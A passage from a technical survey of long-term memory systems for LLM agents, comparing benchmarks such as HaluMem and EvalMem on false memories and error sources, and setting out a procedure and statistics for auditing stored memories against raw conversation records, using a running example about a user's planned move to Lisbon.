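Some conflicts, such as a preference that depends on the situation, have no correct resolution. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) measured how often memory systems returned all sides of such a conflict. Letta, a system in which the agent manages its own memory, did so in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-MEM in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. When the model received all sides, its ability to recognise and diagnose the conflict varied much less between systems. The paper attributes the failures to return all sides mainly to the extraction step. But A-MEM keeps the original messages, so at least some of its failures probably came from search.

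### Do longer context windows make derived memories unnecessary?

If a model can read a million tokens, an agent could give it the entire history. For short histories, few methods work better. On LoCoMo, An's system scored 59.9% with the full conversation, 16 points more than with raw passages. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.8% with the full conversation, higher than with any of the ten memory methods they tested except LycheeMemory.

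The result was reversed on LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories. GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.2% with the full history, and eight of nine memory methods scored higher. With the full history, the model found every statement by the assistant but correctly answered only 48% of the questions about time and 53% of those that required combining information from different sessions. An also found that raw passages scored higher than the full history, 67.4% to 60.6%, although different judges graded the two.

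However, these results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to handle long input better. In the puzzle experiments on repeated rewriting, about 790,000 tokens of padding lowered accuracy by less than four points. Ignoring unrelated puzzles is probably easier than working out which of several statements about a job is current, but the accuracy argument for derived memories is likely getting weaker.

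As with LEDGER, whether derived memory saves tokens depends on how many questions people ask. LycheeMemory used about 305,000 tokens to process a LongMemEval-S history and 8,900 per question after that, while rereading the history takes about 115,000 each time. Derived memory therefore uses fewer tokens in total from the third question on. On the shorter LoCoMo conversations, it breaks even after roughly 10 to 17 questions, depending on which estimate of the conversations' length is right.

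Once a history outgrows the context window, software has to select part of it, but it can do this by searching raw passages instead of derived memories. A longer window makes raw retrieval more attractive, since the model can read more passages at once and a mediocre search is more likely to include the right one. Derived memories will probably remain useful for finding the right part of a long record, but a model that can read that part should answer from the original words.

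## Measuring where false memories arise

Most comparisons of memory systems count correct answers. This shows which system does better, but not why a system fails. Suppose Priya asks in mid-April whether the Lisbon move is still on, and her assistant answers, "Yes, you're moving in May." Any of four stages could be at fault:

| Stage | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| extraction | the model never stored the news in e5, or it made up "in May" when it wrote the memory |
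| updating | it stored the news but left the old plan in place as current |
| retrieval | the stored memories were correct, but the search returned only the plan from March |
| answering | the model had the right memories in its input and still said yes |

A better search would fix only the third fault, and a better answering model would fix only the fourth. A correct answer can also hide a bad memory update that will cause an error on a later question, as Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRUSTMEM*, a paper on training models to update memories.

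### Conversations with an answer key

To test the stages separately, a researcher has to know what the system should have stored after each conversation. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) solved this by inventing the users' lives first and the conversations afterwards. They took short character sketches from a public collection and had GPT-4o check and refine them into profiles covering job, health, friends and six to eight preferences. They then planned changes to each life, such as a new job or a switch from Labradors to Golden Retrievers, and turned the plan into dated events. For each event, a model wrote *memory points* (short statements that a good system should store) and a conversation in which they come up. Finally, they produced questions, each with an answer and the memory points that support it.

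The medium-sized version has 20 users, 30,073 exchanges and about 160,000 tokens per user. It contains 3,467 questions and 14,948 memory points, 3,122 of which replace an earlier one. Eight people reviewed about half of the sessions and judged that the conversation supported 95.7% of the items. They did not check whether the list of memory points was complete. A long version adds unrelated factual and mathematical questions until each history reaches about a million tokens.

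### What a distractor tests

The memory points also include 2,648 *distractors*. These are false statements, similar to true ones, that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant claims to remember that a user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The friends were actually Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stored Mark.

Traces e3 and e4 would work as a distractor, because Priya answered the assistant's question about "your move to Lisbon" by asking for a dentist. A system fails if it stores the move as settled, because that treats the assistant's wording as a fact about Priya. It can still store that she *might* move, because she said so in e1. The test measures whether a system keeps track of who said what. A system with LEDGER's ranking of sources should pass it easily.

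### How HaluMem calculates its scores

After each session, the researchers collect the memories that the system extracted from it. GPT-4o compares these with the memory points and the conversation. Three scores describe extraction:

recall = memory points extracted correctly / memory points that should have been extracted

accuracy = sum of *s* over all stored memories / number of stored memories

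false-memory resistance = distractors not stored / all distractors

Here *s* is 1 if the conversation or the memory points support everything in a stored memory, 0.5 if they support part of it, and 0 if they support none. An accuracy of 60% could therefore mean that 40% of the memories were entirely unsupported, or that 80% contained some unsupported detail.

For updates, GPT-4o decides whether each one was correct, hallucinated (the new memory contains a mistake) or omitted. Each rate uses the same denominator:

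update hallucination rate = wrong updates / all updates that should have happened

The formulas for answers have the same form. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the memory points or invents something, and as an omission if it is incomplete or the system says it doesn't know. An answer that fits both categories counts as hallucinated.

The judge is told to count a detail as supported if the dialogue states it, and has no instruction to discount the assistant's side of the dialogue. A system that stored "Priya is moving to Lisbon" from e3 could therefore fail the distractor test and still get full marks for accuracy. The recall instructions have a rule for a stored memory that is less certain than the memory point, but none for one that is more certain, so HaluMem could easily miss the loss of a hedge, such as Priya's "might".

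### Results on the medium set

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Memories stored | False memories resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 16,291 | 56.8% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 16,230 | 55.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 17,081 | 80.8% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 71,793 | 44.9% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 22,551 | 51.8% |

| System | Updates correct | Updates hallucinated | Updates omitted | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated | Answers omitted |
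|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Mem0 with graph | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 62.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 16.4% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | 47.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to list the memories from a given session.

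MemOS had the best recall and the best answers, but it also stored nearly five memories for every memory point. Its accuracy implies that at least 29,000 of these memories contained something unsupported. Mem0 stored at most about 12,800 such memories. So MemOS had more than twice as many faulty memories as Mem0, even though it gave the fewest hallucinated answers of any system.

One possible reason is that the faulty memories had little time to affect later answers. *Route to Remember* (2026), a paper on choosing between types of memory, notes that HaluMem tests each question only in the session that first makes it answerable. The paper's own protocol repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later, which is a better test of whether old errors come back.

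In the long version, MemOS's recall rose to 82% while its resistance to distractors fell to 29%. Mem0's recall fell to 3%, but this may be a technical failure. It took in more than six times as much text in a quarter of the time, so it probably didn't process much of it properly. It still answered 28% of the questions correctly, but 828 questions (24%) ask about things the user never mentioned, and "I don't know" is the right answer to those.

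### Two misleading scores

Memobase resisted 81% of the false memories, the best result of any system, but it recalled only 15% of the true ones. A system that stores nothing would resist 100%. To see whether a system can tell true memories from false ones, one has to compare how much it stores of each:

| System | True memories stored | Distractors stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% |
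| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% |

On these figures, only MemOS stored true memories at a clearly higher rate than false ones, and Memobase stored a larger share of the distractors than of the true memories. The comparison is rough because the resistance formula doesn't define how to count a partly stored distractor. HaluMem also reports a weighted recall, which gives half credit for partial matches and counts important memories more. By that measure, every system stored true memories at a higher rate than distractors. But the gap for Memobase is only about seven points, so its 81% resistance mostly reflects how few of the true memories it stored.

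The second misleading score is the update hallucination rate, which stays below 2% for every system. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show strong resistance to errors, since few items reach the update stage. A system that never stored Priya's plan to move can't update it wrongly. Among updates that were either correct or hallucinated, about 10% were hallucinated for Memobase, 7% for Supermemory and under 2% for the others.

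Even the omission rate can include search failures as well as update failures. To check an update, the researchers search the store for the ten most relevant memories. If the store contains the new version but the search misses it, the judge records an omission. Memobase's interface limits the length of results instead of the number of memories, so it could return at most 250 tokens for this check. Its 94% omission rate may partly reflect that limit.

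### Tracing an error to its source

HaluMem doesn't score retrieval separately. Chen and colleagues reason that search rarely involves a model generating text, so it isn't a direct source of hallucinations. But a failed search can leave a model to guess, and HaluMem's answer scores don't separate the failed search from the guess. HaluMem bases its conclusion that early errors carry over into answers mainly on the finding that systems that extract more also answer better. It doesn't trace individual wrong answers back to a missing or false memory.

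*EvalMem* (2026) does this for seven systems, using benchmarks that mark the evidence for each answer. For Priya's question, it would check whether the store contains the news from e5, whether the system's own search returned it, and whether the model answers correctly when given e5 directly. On LoCoMo, 32% of all questions were answered wrongly. Retrieval problems affected 22.1% of all questions, storage problems 7.7% and answering problems 6.5%. These add up to more than 32% because an error can have more than one cause. Retrieval problems were also the most common on the other two benchmarks.

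False memories played a small part in these errors. Wrong values in the store affected 1.3% of questions and invented facts 0.8%, while missing facts affected 3.8%. The method counts a false memory only if it relates to a question that the system got wrong, so the stores may have contained more of them.

Retrieval's large share also depends on how *EvalMem* defines a retrieval problem. The definition includes cases where the search finds the evidence but ranks it below fifth place (3.8% of questions) or buries it in irrelevant text (4.4%). One could reasonably attribute these cases to the answering model, which had the evidence in its input and didn't use it. *MemTrace* (2026) emphasises this kind of failure, finding that many wrong answers occur after the relevant evidence is already available.

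A checker can also make mistakes about what is in the store. In *EvalMem*, a simple search using only the question missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be there. Each miss would have led the checker to misclassify a retrieval failure as a storage failure. Searching in several rounds with both the question and the known evidence reduced the misses to 4.4%.

Another paper named *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest operation that caused a failure. The researchers added code to four systems to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. An operation counts as the cause if everything before it was correct and if repairing its output would have led to the right answer, assuming all later steps worked perfectly. People traced 160 failures this way. Mem0's errors often began during extraction or updating, including updates that changed a memory's date but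 not its content. EverMemOS, which also extracts memories, had very few extraction errors and failed more often at retrieval or answering.

Tracing an error to the faulty operation is hard to automate. GPT-5.4 identified the right operation in 19% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and in 46% when it used the better of two search tools. Even this imperfect tracing helped with repairs. When an automatic optimiser rewrote only the prompts of Mem0's faulty operations, the score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without tracing lowered the score to 44.7%.

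The weakest stage of a memory system can differ between benchmarks. *LazyMem* (2026) describes a system that, for each question, retrieves many messages and has a model condense them. Three experts assigned every error to the first stage that failed. With the smaller of two models, condensing caused 13 of 15 errors on LongMemEval but only 12 of 60 on LoCoMo, where retrieval and answering caused 24 each. A designer who tested only on LongMemEval would probably have worked on the wrong stage for conversations like those in LoCoMo.

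### How far to trust HaluMem

Several employees of MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, co-wrote HaluMem. This is a reason to treat MemOS's lead with caution, as with the comparisons by the teams behind Mem0 and REALM. But HaluMem's data and code are public, and the paper reports results unfavourable to MemOS, such as the lowest resistance to false memories.

*EvalMem*, by researchers at universities and the phone maker vivo, ranked MemOS fourth of seven on LoCoMo, sixth on LongMemEval-S and third on its own benchmark. This suggests that MemOS's lead in HaluMem may not extend to other tests. It doesn't refute HaluMem, since *EvalMem* used different questions and included none of the other systems in HaluMem.

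Later papers report higher scores on the medium set, so the original range no longer reflects what memory systems can do. *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% recall and 94.6% correct updates for a small model trained to extract memories. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a system called MOSAIC answered 73.1% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 10.2%. However, these papers don't independently replicate the first comparison. *MemReader*'s row for Zep matches HaluMem's in every figure, so the researchers seem to have copied it instead of running Zep again.

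The new results also complicate HaluMem's account of how errors spread. *MemReader* had the best scores on most extraction and updating measures, yet MemOS gave more correct answers and fewer hallucinated ones. Better extraction evidently isn't enough to produce better answers if retrieval or answering is the bottleneck.

GPT-4o helped to create the users, answered the questions and judged the results, so any blind spots it has could affect every stage. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) relies mainly on LongMemEval because it lists the relevant sessions for each question, whereas all of HaluMem's scores depend on a model judge. Deng and colleagues found that the errors a model judge reported on their three benchmarks were almost always real, and that in the few exceptions the judge was too strict. But they didn't test HaluMem's judge, which has to divide memories into supported and unsupported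 details, a harder task than marking an answer wrong.

The answering prompts limit answers to five or six words, but the judge counts an answer as an omission if any required element is missing. A system with all the right memories could still lose marks on a question with a two-part answer, so the omission rates for answers are probably too high for every system.

The effect of the invented conversations on the results is harder to judge. Real users contradict themselves, joke and leave things half said, which should make extraction harder. They also don't produce eleven facts worth remembering in an average session, and most assistants wouldn't bring up false memories this often. HaluMem's percentages can help Priya compare systems on the same test, but she can't use them to estimate what share of her assistant's memories is false.

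### Another way to classify the errors

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya classify memory errors as commission, omission, distortion or confabulation. They ran a retrieval system with the model Qwen3-32B on LongMemEval, and three people labelled all 500 questions. The labels agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

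In this scheme, an omission is an answer that explicitly indicates the model couldn't find the information. Confabulations occur even when the correct answer is in the model's input. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval can reduce omissions but not confabulations, and that reducing confabulations requires a more faithful answering model.

The abstract doesn't give the share of errors in each category, so it doesn't show which type is most common. The shares would also be hard to generalise from, because the system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly. That is less than half of GPT-4o-mini's score in Zep's tests, where it just read the full history.

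The categories overlap with HaluMem's but don't match them. Here is how the two schemes would probably treat different answers to Priya's question about the move:

| What happens | HaluMem | Conversational Hallucination Drift |
|---|---|---|
| the search misses e5, and the assistant says it doesn't know | omission | omission |
| e5 is in the input, but the assistant says she is moving in May | hallucination | confabulation |
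| only the faulty memory of 9 April is in the input, and the assistant repeats "in May" | hallucination | commission or distortion |
| the assistant gives half of a two-part answer without mentioning a gap | omission | not an omission |

In the third row, the answering model repeated what it was given. The confabulation happened earlier, when a model wrote "in May" into the memory. Neither scheme's label for the answer would show this. HaluMem's separate extraction score could catch it, but with a scheme that labels only answers, someone would also need to check the stored memory.

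*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that persist even when the prompt or sampling settings change, and suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge in these cases. Percentages for "confabulation" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the definitions. If a system logs the exact memories it gave the model for each answer, an auditor can apply any of these definitions later.

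## Auditing derived memories against the record

An audit of Priya's assistant has to compare its memory with the event record, because there is no answer key for Priya like the one for HaluMem's invented users.

### The procedure

An auditor, who may be a person or a program, can check a live memory store in six steps:

1. Copy the memory store and note the last log entry it could have drawn on. Otherwise the agent may rewrite a memory during the audit.
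2. Split each memory into single claims. Dates, degrees of certainty and links such as "because" need checking too, so none of them should get lost in the split.
3. Follow the provenance pointers to the raw traces and read them, including who wrote them and when.
4. Search the rest of the record for other traces that support the claim, contradict it or came later and changed the situation.
5. Give each claim a label.
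6. Rewrite faulty memories from the raw traces, without showing the model the old wording. Then audit the new version, since a rewrite can add new errors.

Six labels cover most cases:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| supported | a trace states it with the same certainty | "Priya asked for a dentist on 10 March" |
| overstated | the traces support only a weaker claim | "Priya dislikes Berlin" |
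| inferred | the traces make it likely but don't state it | "Priya lives in Berlin" |
| outdated | it had some support until a later trace overturned it | "Priya may get a job in Lisbon" |
| contradicted | a trace from the same time shows otherwise | "On 10 March, Priya asked about flats in Lisbon" |
| unsupported | the search found nothing to support it | "Priya moves in May" |

"Inferred" is a fault only if the memory presents the inference as something Priya said.

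An audit needs to check both whether the record justified each claim when the model wrote it and whether the claim still holds. For example, "Priya may get a job in Lisbon" was accurate on 3 March but outdated a month later. An audit that checked only whether the claim still holds would count it as the model's error, even though the news that outdated it came later. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that people usually skip checking whether claims still hold.

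The pointers may also omit something that influenced the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing an agent's evidence, warns that stale or planted memories can influence a claim without appearing among its sources. Software should therefore log the model's entire input whenever the model writes a memory, as well as the traces it cites.

### The memory of 9 April

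Priya's assistant stored this memory: "Priya moves to Lisbon in May for a new job because she dislikes Berlin; she has signed up for Portuguese lessons." It contains five main claims:

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is moving to Lisbon | in e1, she "might" move "if the job comes through" | overstated |
| the move is in May | no mention of any month | unsupported |
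| she has a new job there | a possible job in e1, which falls through in e5 | outdated |
| her dislike of Berlin is the reason | a remark about the winters in e2, with no link to the move | unsupported |
| she has signed up for Portuguese lessons | the same statement in e6 | supported |

Only the last claim is supported as stated. If the memory's pointers led only to e1, e2 and e6, an auditor who stopped after step 3 would call the job claim overstated and never learn that the job had fallen through. A poorly designed program could also make the opposite mistake and count the assistant's question in e3 as support for the move.

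To repair the memory, someone gives a model the six traces with their dates and sources. A good result would be:

"In March, Priya considered moving to Lisbon if a job came through (e1). On 2 April, she said the job had fallen through (e5). Berlin winters wear her down (e2). On 9 April, she said she had signed up for Portuguese lessons (e6)."

This version leaves open whether she still wants to move, because she hasn't said. Deleting the four faulty claims would have been easier, but then the assistant would have a record of the lessons and not of the lost job.

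### Citations that fall short

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested how often the passages a memory cites contain enough evidence for it. For each of 400 memories that two systems had written from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations, they compared what the cited passages supported with what a wider search supported. The search added as many as 12 passages from before the memory was created and didn't count earlier memories as independent evidence.

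The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem memories. The wider search in step 4 found the missing support for about 60% of these. An audit that checked only the citations would have flagged 187 of the 400 memories, 112 of them wrongly.

About a fifth of the memories remained unsupported even after the search. In one case, the user Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and describes her friends as supportive, but the memory describes her as actively building the academy and her friends as supporting this effort.

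Splitting a memory into claims can hide such errors. Liu and Zhao built 512 test records and compared several ways of checking them. The model Qwen3-30B caught 16.5% of the unsupported relations when it checked isolated facts and 60.8% when it checked each memory as a whole. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0% and 93.7%. An auditor who split Priya's memory into "she may move" and "Berlin winters wear her down" would approve both without checking the "because" that connected them.

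Listing each relation as a separate claim didn't work for every model. Gemma caught 98.7% of the unsupported relations this way, while Qwen caught 29.1%. Checking both the separate claims and the whole sentence therefore seems sensible.

Related facts in the record make a false connection harder to catch. When these facts were scattered across a conversation, Qwen caught only about a tenth of the unsupported connections with either method. When Liu and Zhao replaced the related facts with irrelevant passages, the share of false memories that verifiers accepted fell from 65–88% to 0–10%. The verifiers apparently accepted a connection because they could find both things it connected.

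### How many errors a verifier catches

Suppose a store contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A verifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 135 claims, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the flags a person reviews will be false alarms. Ten unsupported claims will remain among the 865 that passed.

Current verifiers can be much worse than this. Liu and Zhao had three models decide whether to accept 391 of the memories, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. The table shows how often each model rejected the unsupported memories ("caught") and the supported ones ("false alarms"):

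| Evidence and method | Qwen: caught | Qwen: false alarms | Gemma: caught | Gemma: false alarms | Llama 3.3 70B: caught | Llama 3.3 70B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| citations only | 15% | 10% | 33% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| wider search | 19% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| wider search, with a check of each claim and relation | 23% | 9% | 41% | 6% | 12% | 3% |

With more evidence, Gemma and Llama rejected fewer good memories but also accepted more bad ones. Even the most thorough check missed 59–88% of the unsupported memories. If Gemma's rates in the last row applied to the 1,000 claims, Gemma would flag about 96 of them, 41 correctly, and miss 59 errors.

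These are mid-sized open models, and the strongest current models may do better. Other models produced the reference labels, and a further model settled disagreements, so some apparent misses could be labelling mistakes. However, human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the misses.

More detailed checking can also increase false alarms. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional true details about supported memories, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. Some increase is expected because each added check is another chance for error. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct memory with five claims has a 23% chance of at least one. Rejecting an entire memory after one flag would therefore discard a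 lot of good material, but an auditor who labels claims separately can recheck the flagged one.

False alarms matter because a missing memory can do as much harm as a false one. In a controlled test by Liu and Zhao, wrong answers rose by 84–93 percentage points when they replaced a correct memory with a distorted one, and by 93–99.5 points when they removed it. They picked questions that depended on the memory, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to delete flagged memories automatically.

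The verifier may also miss the same errors as the writer. If both models have learned that people move for jobs and better weather, both will treat the sentence about Priya as plausible. Using a verifier from another company could help, although models trained on similar text probably share many of these associations.

An auditor can estimate a verifier's catch rate by planting errors in claims that a person has confirmed. The auditor removes a "might", changes a month or adds a "because", then counts how many of the altered claims the verifier flags. This estimate will probably be too high, because invented errors can be easier to catch than real ones. When Gemma judged whole memories, it caught 94% of the unsupported relations in the constructed records but only 23% of the unsupported memories in the real ones, even with the wider search.

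### What a clean sample proves

If a store is too large to check in full, a person can check a random sample of claims. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300

For *p* = 1%, that is about 5%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%, which still allows for about 1,000 errors in a store of 100,000 claims.

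The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker catches only 41% of errors, the limit rises to 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the claims were chosen independently. Checking five claims from each of 60 memories would give weaker evidence, because errors tend to occur together, as in the memory of 9 April. A random sample can easily miss a single false claim about an allergy, so an auditor should check the most consequential memories separately.

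### Measuring drift between versions

A single audit shows the state of the memory on one day. To see whether it is getting worse, an auditor can compare successive versions using two counts. The first is the share of claims that the record supports. The second is the number of claims that the model added or changed without a new trace to justify it. Here are three invented versions of Priya's memory:

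| Version | Text | Supported claims | New or changed claims | Of these, not justified by a new trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "Priya might move to Lisbon if a job comes through. Berlin winters wear her down." | 2 of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 March | "Priya is moving to Lisbon for a job. Berlin winters wear her down." | 1 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 April | the memory with five claims | 1 of 5 | 3 | 2 |

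The second count shows that the memory began to state the plan as a fact on 10 March, although Priya said nothing new about it that day. But this count covers only changes, so it leaves out the failure to change the job claim after e5. The first count includes that failure, as long as the auditor checks each version against the record up to that version's date. A model could raise the first count by deleting everything except the lessons, so an auditor should also count how many important traces the memory leaves out.

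Liu and Zhao tracked two kinds of drift over four rounds of rewriting. When Gemma wrote the memories, the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7%, and the share that presented a plan or possibility as more or less certain than it was rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both shares ended above 90%. Other conditions, including the writer's settings and the sample of memories, also varied between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

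### Why embedding distance misses reversals

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, suggest an automatic measure of drift. It is part of the Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, a design for controlling how agents change their memories. The measure is

δ = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

where *M* is the current memory, *K* is an ideal true reference, *E* converts each into an embedding and sim is the cosine similarity of the two. Since nobody has the ideal reference, Lam and colleagues suggest using an unchangeable log of raw observations in its place. A value of 0 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

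This is cheap to compute, but two texts can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings. A very simple embedding, which just counts words, makes the problem easy to see. Suppose it were true that "Priya is moving to Lisbon in May". Three other sentences would have these distances from it:

| Sentence | Shared words | Distance δ |
|---|---|---|
| "Priya is not moving to Lisbon in May" | 7 | 0.06 |
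| "Priya is moving to Lisbon in June" | 6 | 0.14 |
| "In May Priya relocates to Portugal's capital" | 4 | 0.43 |

The sentence that reverses the meaning has the smallest distance, and the accurate paraphrase has the largest. With modern embeddings, the paraphrase would be much closer, but a single "not" may still have little effect. The effect shrinks as the text gets longer. With word counts, adding "not" to a text of 500 different words gives a distance of only 0.001.

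Yang and colleagues give an example of a change this small in *TRUSTMEM*. A memory agent read about Voltaire's place in 18th-century Paris and recorded him as a 17th-century writer.

Embedding distance can also flag an accurate summary. Priya's full record includes a request for a dentist and would soon include hundreds of other messages, so an accurate note about Lisbon could be far from the record as a whole. The measure may help auditors choose which memories to check first, but a low value isn't evidence that a memory is accurate.

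### What SSGM proposes and what it tests

SSGM also includes rules for changing and reading memories. Before the agent stores an update, software checks it against a set of protected core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. When the agent reads its memory, software filters out entries that are too old or that the user isn't allowed to see. The system also periodically compares the working memory with the log and corrects the memory to match.

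The first rule would not have stopped the claim "in May", because that claim contradicts nothing Priya said. The rule could even preserve an error. If "Priya is moving to Lisbon for a job" had become a core fact, the software might have rejected the news in e5. Lam and colleagues recognise this danger and give the example of a user who changes address.

Regular correction can limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after *T* updates can reach *T*ε. If the system corrects the memory every *N* updates, the error can reach only about *N*ε plus any error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.01, the error could reach 1 after 100 uncorrected updates, but correcting every 10 updates would limit it to about 0.1.

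The theorem assumes that the correction works, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Also, if ε is the cosine distance between one version and the next, the errors don't simply add up. Two rewrites that each turn the embedding by 30 degrees in the same direction have a distance of 0.13 each, but together they produce a distance of 0.5.

Lam and colleagues describe SSGM as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. They propose three hypotheses for others to test: that the controls limit drift, that access rules reduce leaks between users, and that checking for contradictions slows writes to memory. The evidence for periodically rebuilding memories from the log therefore comes from the experiments with repeated rewriting, not from the theorem.

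### Training a model to write better memories

Checking memories as the model writes them could prevent some errors from reaching the store. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang and colleagues use such a check to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to update its memory:

1. The model reads a chunk of text and its current memory, then proposes entries to write, revise or remove. Software carries out the changes.
2. Another model, the *transition verifier*, looks at the chunk, the changes and the affected entries. It checks whether the update kept the important new information, preserved valid old information and added only supported content. It then gives a score from 0 to 1.
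3. The training program repeats this so that it has eight alternative runs for each text. It computes a reward for every update, with the verifier's score multiplied by 0.1. The largest parts of the reward are for later answering questions correctly and for producing changes that the software can carry out.
4. The program compares each reward with the average of the eight and makes the updates that did better more likely.
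5. It also takes the updates with the highest and lowest verifier scores. If they differ by more than 0.15, it trains the model to prefer the first to the second.

Step 5 uses only the ranking, so it can work even if the verifier's scores are poorly calibrated. On 463 held-out examples, the trained model averaged 66.3 points on tasks such as answering questions and classifying text. It averaged 58.7 when trained without the verifier's reward, and 60.3 when trained with the verifier's score as an ordinary reward and no ranking.

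Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini look for major errors in the updates. It found omissions in 8.08% of them, distorted facts in 0.14% and hallucinations in 0.01%. They report half the hallucination rate of the best competitor, but the difference is only between 0.01% and 0.02%. They mention no human check of these judgements.

The results on HaluMem are much less reassuring, with an accuracy of 67.8%, which implies that at least 32% of the model's stored memories contained something unsupported. The two tests use different texts and definitions, but a gap this large suggests that the 0.01% figure depends heavily on what the judge counted as a major error. The HaluMem figures for answers are also hard to interpret, because 55.2% are listed as correct, 6.1% as hallucinated and 12.5% as omissions, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

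One of the paper's model memories also adds a small detail that isn't in the source text. The text places the Australian air force base RAAF Base Edinburgh 25 km north of Adelaide, and the memory adds "near Edinburgh, South Australia", which the model may have guessed from the base's name. The addition is easy to overlook because the guess is reasonable.

A more basic limitation is that the verifier accepts content supported by either the new text or the previous memory. If the error "Priya moves in May" is already in memory, an update that repeats it will pass, and one that removes it could even lose points for failing to preserve old information. This kind of check can reduce new errors, but finding old ones still requires the raw traces.

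### Checking summaries with ordinary code

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, describe ProactMem, which does check its summaries against raw events. The system observes data such as step counts, home sensors or activity in a code repository, and decides when to offer help. At the end of each day, a model summarises the events as a set of labelled values, such as an activity, a place and a time, and cites the events it used. Ordinary code then accepts a summary *d* only if

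*F*(*d*) ⊆ the union of *F*(*e*) over all cited events *e*

where *F* is the set of labelled values. In other words, every value in the summary has to appear in at least one cited event. The code also checks that the events belong to the right person and time period.

A check like this would catch a changed date that an embedding comparison might miss, and it doesn't depend on a second model's judgement. But it works only for information with clear labels, and "I might move to Lisbon if the job comes through" is hard to reduce to labelled values without losing some of its meaning. Because the rule pools the values from all cited events, a summary could also pass the check while combining an activity from one event with a place from another.

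Summaries of single days don't capture habits, which raises a reasonable objection to auditing in general. "Priya usually walks in the evening" can be a useful memory even though no single event proves it. ProactMem handles such generalisations by testing them against past days. A model proposes a pattern with a trigger and an expected behaviour, such as "if Priya finishes work before six, she goes for a walk". Code counts the days on which the trigger occurred and the behaviour followed (*f*) or didn't (*v*), leaving out days with missing data. It then calculates

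confidence = *f* / (*f* + *v*)

lift = confidence / share of all comparable days with the behaviour

Suppose Priya finished early on 8 of 20 days and went for a walk on 6 of those 8, which gives a confidence of 0.75. If she walked on 10 of the 20 days overall, the lift is 1.5, so she walked more often than usual after finishing early. ProactMem accepts a pattern with at least three supporting days, a confidence of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 1.

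These thresholds are quite low. A lift of 1 means the trigger made no difference. If Priya walks on half of all evenings regardless of when she finishes work, a meaningless trigger that occurred on six days has about a 66% chance of passing. But the counts let an auditor see how strong the evidence is, and they are a good model for the "inferred" label. A memory that states "walked on 6 of 8 early evenings" is easier to check than one that states "loves evening walks".

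Li and colleagues tested the system on 4,539 events from 17 people, homes and code repositories, using GPT-5.6 Luna. They measured F1, which here combines how many of its offers were appropriate and how many good opportunities it found:

| Version | Physical activity | Home | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| No check of summaries against events | 47.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
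| No test of patterns against past days | 42.7% | 54.4% | 48.1% |

Both checks helped, and testing the patterns helped more. These scores measure how well the system timed its offers, not how many false summaries the checks caught.

### Repairing what a false memory has affected

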